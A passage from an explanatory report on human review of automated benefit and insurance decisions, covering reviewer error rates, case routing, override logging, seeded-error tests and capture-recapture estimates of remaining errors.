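| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier and smaller review of 22,427 automated findings.

Even with human involvement, the error rate was very high, and almost 10,000 of the findings that staff had a part in were wrong. Staff may have helped, but the comparison doesn't show that they halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to people at random, and employees may have received cases in which fraud was more likely. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks.

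The likely reason is that fraud requires intent, and neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered letter proves intent. An employee who checked only that the figures differed and that no reply had arrived would have confirmed a false accusation. Phoning the claimant might have revealed within minutes that the questionnaire had never reached them.

### The dispute over human review

Critics say that nominal review shifts blame to staff. Green argues that officials and vendors take credit when an algorithm works, while frontline employees become scapegoats when it fails, even though they control neither its design nor its purpose. The evidence is mostly examples, and Cigna's only partly supports the criticism. Managers drew up the list of codes, but doctors signed the denial letters and were named in the news. The lawsuits, however, are against the company.

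Critics also say that human review makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green objects that if the court doubted the scores, it should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it. Wilson and colleagues call the vaguer promises of a "human in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. These examples show that institutions use human review to justify their systems, but not that they would have abandoned the systems without it. Michigan ran a far worse system for almost two years with no reviewer in many cases.

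Defenders reply that trained reviewers with time and authority catch errors that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Green's own article mentions some supporting evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff were able to override many of the errors made by a tool for screening reports of child neglect. The independent doctor in the vitamin D case also had the whole file and did not have a batch of 50 to clear. However, training has failed to remove automation bias, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not cancel out the AI's discrimination even though they were free to reject its advice. They had no extra facts or feedback, though, so the experiment did not test the conditions that defenders have in mind.

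The defenders' claim is plausible for wrong facts and unusual circumstances. It is much weaker for mistakes in the rule itself, because a caseworker may have learned the rule from the same software. Green would still allow human oversight, but agencies would have to justify in writing why they want an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public would have to approve this before the agency used the system. Most defenders could accept the demand for evidence, and an agency can collect some of it by planting errors among its cases.

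### Choosing which cases a person sees

An organisation can have a person approve every decision, review only exceptions, or check a random sample. A calculation for the household agency shows how much the choice matters. All the figures are assumptions:

- The agency decides 20,000 applications a year, of which 400 decisions are wrong.
- A reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for reviews, after leave, training and meetings.
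- A proper review takes 20 minutes, or 30 for an exception, and catches 70 per cent of the wrong decisions it covers.
- A review of less than four minutes catches 20 per cent.
- The agency classes 2,400 cases as exceptions, and they contain half of the wrong decisions.

| Design | Cases reviewed | Minutes per case | Reviewers needed | Wrong decisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, with enough time | 20,000 | 20 | 5.6 | 280 |
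| Every decision, with one reviewer | 20,000 | 3.6 | 1 | 80 |
| Exceptions only | 2,400 | 30 | 1 | 140 |
| Random sample | 300 | 20 | 0.1 | 4 |

With one reviewer, the agency catches more errors by reviewing exceptions than by having that person approve every decision, as long as the exceptions contain more than about 29 per cent of the wrong decisions. Reviewing the random sample catches almost no errors, but it takes only 100 hours and gives a rough estimate of the agency's error rate.

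It makes sense for a reviewer to approve every decision when there are few cases and a mistake would do serious harm. If the agency made 600 findings of fraud a year, reviewing each one for 20 minutes would take 200 hours, which is surely justified for accusations this serious.

Another option is to let the software approve cases but not refuse them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this rule for humanitarian aid, where the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The model has not been trained on real data, so this is still a design. The principle is good, but Cigna's process outwardly follows it too, since software pays the matching claims and a doctor signs the denials. The rule protects people only if the organisation employs enough reviewers for the number of refusals. Spending even three minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have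 taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for two months. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. He was right, but an insurer that cannot afford to review its refusals could also make fewer of them, for example by asking for a missing diagnosis before it denies a claim.

For the household benefit, the agency might send a case to a person when:

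- the law calls for a judgement, such as whether a family can reasonably use its savings
- a fact is missing or two sources disagree, such as a date of birth that differs between the form and the population register
- income or savings are so close to a limit that a small mistake in the figures would change the result
- the agency is about to stop a payment that a family already receives
- the family asks for a review or sends new evidence.

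A learned model can often output a confidence score, which lets an agency send the least certain cases to reviewers. Written rules produce no such score, so if an age limit is wrong, the engine refuses a five-year-old's family in the same way as it correctly refuses a family with an income of 5,000 euros.

The conditions for sending a case to review are also encoded rules, so they can contain the same mistakes. If the agency sent every refusal involving a "young child" to a caseworker, but the programmer had wrongly defined that as under five, the caseworker would never see the refusals of families with five-year-olds. This is the best reason to also review a small random sample of the cases that meet none of the conditions.

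### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed how people check an AI system's work when they have too little time. In four workshops, 12 students and researchers with marking experience checked grades the system had given. Each had 20 minutes for two sets of 41 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

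Most participants began by marking every answer again, and found this inefficient and frustrating. They later thought it better to focus on certain answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students who would narrowly fail. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. When the participants designed their own screens, all four groups sorted or grouped the answers by importance. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer because they expected it to lead reviewers to mark everything again.

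Faas and colleagues ran small workshops and did not measure how many wrong grades the participants found. Still, the participants' preference for easy cases suggests that the agency should decide the order in which cases are reviewed. Leaving out the button suits someone who monitors a whole system, but a family that asks for a review needs an answer about its own case.

For those individual cases, the order of information on the screen probably matters as much as its content. A caseworker who first sees "does not qualify" will tend to look for confirmation. The household agency could use this order instead:

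1. The screen shows the family's documents and its own account, without the engine's result.
2. The caseworker enters the facts that matter, such as the youngest child's date of birth.
3. The screen shows the relevant sentence of the law and any entry in the interpretation record. The caseworker enters a result.
4. The screen shows the engine's result and reasons, and highlights any difference.
5. The caseworker confirms the engine's result or overrides it.

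Suppose the engine has refused the family with an income of 1,800 euros and a five-year-old. The caseworker enters the child's age, reads "a child under six" and writes "qualifies", so the disagreement is obvious when the engine's result appears. The conscientious caseworker described earlier, who relied on the engine's screen, let the same refusal stand. The method is slower because the caseworker has to enter facts that the engine already has, so it suits a queue of exceptions better than the approval of every case. It is a reasonable precaution but remains unproven. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's grades appeared beside the applicants' details from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether a different order would have helped.

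Twenty experts in computer science, psychology, law and other fields have since produced a more general framework, following a seminar in 2025. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is a stricter test than whether somebody signed. They list five things a reviewer depends on, which the agency can check against the case of the five-year-old:

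| Condition | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The file contains the child's date of birth |
| The reviewer notices it | The date is not buried on page 14 of a scanned form |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | The text of the law is on the screen |
| The reviewer is able to act | The caseworker has the authority and skill to override, and is willing to do so |
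| The action is possible in practice | The software accepts a different result, and an override doesn't take an hour of paperwork |

The last condition is easy to neglect. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes two pages of explanation, busy caseworkers will confirm it. The agency can reduce the imbalance by requiring a short reason for either decision.

Managers can also undermine a good design by setting targets. Gaube and colleagues warn against rewarding people for accepting outputs quickly, and a monthly count of cleared cases, like Cigna's, could easily become such a reward. The household agency would do better to set no target for individual caseworkers and to look into reviews that take under three minutes. A review of a few seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file, though a caseworker can also take longer without reading it.

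### Recording an override

An override should change the family's result and leave a record that other people can use. The record needs the version of the rule, the engine's result, the caseworker's result, the evidence and the reason. A free-text reason is hard to count, so the caseworker should also choose a category:

| Reason | Household example | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| A fact was wrong | Somebody typed an income of 8,100 euros instead of 1,800 | The caseworker corrects it; the data team looks for similar mistakes |
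| The rule contradicts the source text | The engine refused a family with a five-year-old | A lawyer treats it as an objection to the rule |
| The law allows a judgement | A court has frozen the family's savings | Nobody, unless the same judgement becomes routine |
| The rule doesn't cover the situation | A child spends alternate weeks with each parent | A lawyer decides and updates the interpretation record |
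| The caseworker thinks the law is unfair | Savings are 10,200 euros and the family is struggling | The override is invalid; the official responsible for the benefit hears the complaint |

The last category never justifies an override, but it is worth having because, without it, caseworkers may record such complaints under another category.

Overrides that take a benefit away need a second person, because they do more immediate harm than overrides that grant one. The American judges who overrode recommendations for release show that discretion can make decisions harsher. The agency could let one caseworker turn a refusal into an approval but require two for the reverse. Approvals can also be wrong or even corrupt, so a supervisor should check a sample of them.

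### From overrides back to the rule

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In a benefits agency, a caseworker would correct individual results, a team responsible for the rules would look for patterns and change the system, and a compliance officer would make sure the agency met its legal duties. Anyone who finds a problem they cannot solve passes it to another layer. The researchers applied a template for documenting these roles to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two people shared oversight and that each might leave it to the other. The exercise showed that the template is usable but did not show that it reduces harm.

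The connection between caseworkers and the rule team is the most likely to fail, because a serious error in a rule may produce very few overrides. Suppose "under five" wrongly refuses 200 families a year. If 12 per cent of them reach a reviewer, the same share as for all applications, and reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the errors, the agency will record about 17 overrides a year. Divided among three caseworkers, that is about one override each every two months, so none of them is likely to notice a pattern. A report that flagged any rule with three overrides in a month would also miss the error in most months.

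A single override should therefore be enough to open an objection when the caseworker made it on the grounds that a rule contradicts the law. The objection should carry the deadlines and power of suspension described earlier. The search for earlier cases would then find all 200 families, including the ones whose cases nobody reviewed.

Counting is more useful for the other categories. Thirty mistyped incomes in a month, for example, may mean that the form is confusing. If caseworkers disregard frozen savings in every case where a court order exists, the lawyer might consider adding a question about court orders to the engine. Somebody should add up these figures for each rule and for the whole agency, because each caseworker sees only part of the total. Comparing caseworkers also helps. If one overrides 15 per cent of similar cases and another overrides none, at least one of them is probably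 applying the rule wrongly.

The rule team should tell the caseworker what happened to each objection. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and a caseworker who gets no reply to reports will probably stop writing them. Once the agency has corrected a rule, overrides because of that mistake should stop. If they continue, either the correction didn't work or the same mistake remains somewhere else.

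## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An agency can have signed reviews, trained caseworkers and a complete log of overrides and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss. Other fields have the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators who use public information, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible practice in that field. When nobody has measured how many errors reviewers catch, planners have to guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food benefits, assumes that human review corrects 80 per cent of the real errors it examines. An assumed rate is reasonable in a simulation, but an auditor judging a real agency needs a measured one.

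### Evidence that a review took place

Signatures, minutes and training logs show that a review took place, but not which errors the reviewer would have noticed. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the US regulator of audit firms, warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. It also warns auditors not to assume that a control works just because they found no misstatements.

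The regulator's current standard, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and repeating the work. Asking alone is not sufficient. For the household rule, an auditor could ask the lawyer how the review went, watch the next one, read the lawyer's notes, or have another lawyer repeat the review from the statute. The standard was written for company accounts, but the ranking suits business rules equally well.

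Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, similarly contrast checklists with empirical tests for the EU's AI Act. A checklist might include whether somebody has told the reviewer about automation bias, which an organisation could satisfy with one training slide. An empirical test would give reviewers a system to monitor and measure whether they detected its bad outputs. Such tests are expensive and need people who know how to run user studies, and the results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist result is unclear. It would be better to base that decision on the harm a missed error could do, because a checklist result can be clear even when reviewers catch no errors.

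### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a fault that a tester puts into a copy of the rules before a reviewer checks it. The tester starts from rules that specialists have verified, changes some of them and keeps a private list of the changes. The detection rate is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer reports.

Suppose the household agency seeds 40 faults in a copy of its rules and a lawyer finds 28, a detection rate of 70 per cent. The 40 faults are only a sample of those that could occur, so the lawyer's true rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 82 per cent (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). Finding 7 faults out of 10 would also give 70 per cent, but the interval would be about 40 to 89 per cent, too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

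The interval allows for chance but not for unrealistic faults. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed seeding software with faults in 1972. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports the main objection, that seeded faults are much easier to find than natural ones. A fair test therefore needs every type of fault that occurs in practice, from wrong limits to missing exceptions and misread clauses. The organisation's own past mistakes are probably the best source. Briand and colleagues used data from NASA experiments in which researchers put back faults that developers had made. The household agency could put "under five" back into a copy of its rule and give it to lawyers who had not heard about the original mistake.

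Reviewers may also check more carefully when they know they are taking a test. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's scientific judgement, recommends comparing neutral conditions with an explicit audit and recording the time taken. An agency could tell half its lawyers that a copy contains errors and give it to the other half as an ordinary release. If the first group found 85 per cent of the faults and the second found 50 per cent, the lawyers would evidently have the skill, and the agency should look at their workload and deadlines before buying more training. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not when. Spreading the faults over several releases also helps, because reviewers will recognise a copy with dozens of mistakes as a test.

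The same method works for individual decisions. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The household agency could add invented families who were wrongly refused to the caseworkers' queue, as long as the software cannot send letters or payments to those families.

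A regression test or a caseworker may still catch a fault that the lawyer misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that both their automated monitors and their human reviewers miss. An agency could calculate the same figure for its whole process in a test environment, and a regulator would learn more from it than from the lawyer's score alone.

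### Why false alarms count too

A reviewer can raise the detection rate simply by objecting to more rules. The false alarm rate, the share of correct rules that the reviewer wrongly reports as faulty, exposes this. Suppose the test copy contains 200 rules, of which 40 have a seeded fault and 160 are correct:

| Reviewer | Faults reported | Correct rules reported | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
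|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyer | 28 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 70% | 5% |
| Someone objecting to 70% of rules at random | 28 of 40 | 112 of 160 | 70% | 70% |
| Someone objecting to everything | 40 of 40 | 160 of 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Someone approving everything | 0 of 40 | 0 of 160 | 0% | 0% |

The random objector matches the careful lawyer's detection rate without reading anything. False alarms also do harm, because a team that has to answer 112 groundless objections will probably stop taking objections seriously.

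Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty rules from correct ones from the reviewer's general readiness to object. A common measure of the ability is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful lawyer scores about 2.2 and the random objector scores 0. Suppose that after a training course the lawyer finds 34 of the 40 faults but wrongly reports 32 correct rules. The detection rate has risen from 70 to 85 per cent, yet d′ has slipped to about 1.9. The course seems to have made the lawyer more suspicious without improving the lawyer's judgement. That could still be worthwhile for a rule whose errors do serious harm.

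A second specialist should check each apparent false alarm before anyone counts it, because the reviewer may have found a real error that the tester didn't know about.

### The two-reviewer estimate

Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the lawyer who found 70 per cent of the seeded errors also found 14 real ones, and the real ones were equally easy to find, there were probably about 20 real errors in total (14 ÷ 0.7), of which about six remain.

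In 1973 another software researcher, Basin, replaced the seeded faults with a second tester. The idea comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch carry a mark. If most do, the population is small.

Suppose two lawyers check the same rules separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second lawyer found half of the first lawyer's errors, and so may have found about half of all the errors. If 15 is half, the total is 30:

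estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the lawyers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves an estimated five undiscovered. The estimate is valid only if the lawyers work independently and all errors are about equally easy to find, but the lawyers need not be equally good at finding them.

Lawyers with the same training are likely to break the last condition. Suppose the rules contain another 20 errors that neither lawyer could recognise, because both learned the benefit law before it was amended. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 50 and 25 errors remain instead of five. The estimate is also too low if the lawyers discuss the rules while they work, because that increases the overlap between their lists.

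The estimate can come out too high. If one lawyer concentrates on income and the other on savings, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. Two descriptions of one error can also be counted as two errors, so somebody has to match the lists carefully and remove false alarms before calculating the estimate.

Pairing a benefits lawyer with a former caseworker or a welfare adviser should reduce shared blind spots. Their different interests may make the estimated number of errors too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it leads to an unnecessary review rather than an unjustified release.

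### How accurate the estimates are

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known faults. The documents were written in ordinary language, so they resemble rules encoded in controlled language more than program code does. Software professionals at NASA inspected them. The researchers combined the inspectors' individual results into imaginary teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the true number of faults.

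Most estimates were too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, a shorter account by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, reports that with three inspectors even the best version's estimates were typically more than 27 per cent too low. With four or five, the typical error of the best versions fell to between 5 and 16 per cent. Unlike the simple formula, those versions allow some faults to be harder to find than others.

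El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, reached a more favourable conclusion from computer simulations. An estimator that allowed for inspectors of different ability led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than a policy of never repeating one, though that is a weak baseline. They say the estimator works well when its assumptions hold, but real reviewers may not meet them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, conclude that software work does not fully meet the assumptions and that the method therefore underestimates the number of remaining faults.

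Small counts also make the estimate unstable. If the two lawyers had both found 8 of the same errors instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37.5, and the number still undetected would rise from 5 to about 10. If they had both found 12 of the same errors, only 2 would remain undetected. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) therefore prefer a range to a single figure in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

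It may also be worth asking reviewers what share of the errors they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors made this estimate for faults, and the median error of their estimates was zero. However, individual estimates can be far too high or too low even when the median error is zero, and a lawyer facing a release date has a reason to overestimate.

All these studies concern software inspectors, and even in that field, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that more experience of using the method in practice was needed. When two lawyers review business rules, it is safest to treat the estimate of remaining errors as a rough minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to review the rules again, but the rules may not be ready for release even if the estimate is zero.

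### What a low override rate means

Suppose the household agency's caseworkers review 2,400 decisions in a year and override 24, or 1 per cent. Either the engine is nearly always right or the caseworkers are approving whatever they see. A higher rate would not prove that they catch errors, because people can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias, and because Colorado's evidence rule gives managers a reason to want overrides on file.

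To tell the two explanations apart, the agency can take a random 300 of the 2,376 confirmed decisions and have an experienced specialist decide them again. The specialist should work from the family's documents and the statute, without seeing the earlier results. Here are two possible outcomes, assuming that all 24 overrides were correct:

| Wrong decisions among the 300 | Estimated errors the caseworkers missed | Share of all errors they caught |
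|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 75% |
| 21 | 166 | 13% |

The override rate is 1 per cent in both rows. In the first, the rules make few errors and the caseworkers catch most of them. In the second, the caseworkers miss about seven errors for each one they correct. The first result is less certain, because one error in 300 is also consistent with more than 40 missed errors over the year. Adding seeded cases to the queue would test the caseworkers directly, even when real errors are rare.

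### Review times and rule changes

To decide which review times are suspiciously short, an auditor can time a competent person reading a typical file and then ask about every review that took much less time. The auditor can also compare a reviewer's times across cases. A caseworker who spends two minutes on both a one-page form and a 30-page appeal probably isn't reading the appeal.

Faster reviews can be as accurate as slower ones. In one of three user studies described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an AI agent's work with a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An agency that measured only speed and satisfaction would have concluded that the interface improved oversight.

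The number of rule changes is just as ambiguous. A year without changes may mean that the law was stable or that nobody checked the rules, and a year with fifty may reflect diligent reviewers or careless drafting. The auditor can resolve much of this ambiguity by listing every amendment to the source text and looking for the matching change in the rules. In the Australian cancellations case, this comparison would have shown an amendment from "must" to "may" with no change to the software.

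Sorting corrections by who found the error also helps. If reviewers found three of last year's 12 errors before release and families reported the other nine in complaints, the reviewers are missing a lot, even if their reviews lead to many changes.

Like targets for clearing cases, targets for finding errors can backfire. Briand and colleagues note that when an organisation sets a minimum number of faults for an acceptable inspection, inspectors may be tempted to find just enough to pass.

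### Records to request

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Signed reviews with rule version numbers | Did somebody review the version now in use? |
| Reviewers' notes and expected results, dated before the test run | What did the reviewer actually check? |
| Results of seeded tests, including the faults used and the false alarms | How many errors do reviewers catch, and how often do they object to correct rules? |
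| Two reviewers' separate error lists, made before they compared notes | At least how many errors probably remain? |
| Override log with reasons, and a blind repeat of some confirmed decisions | Is the override rate low because the decisions are right? |
| Review times and caseloads | Did reviewers have time to read the files? |
| Legal amendments matched to rule changes | Did every change in the law reach the software? |
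| Corrections sorted by who found the error | Do reviewers find errors before the people affected do? |
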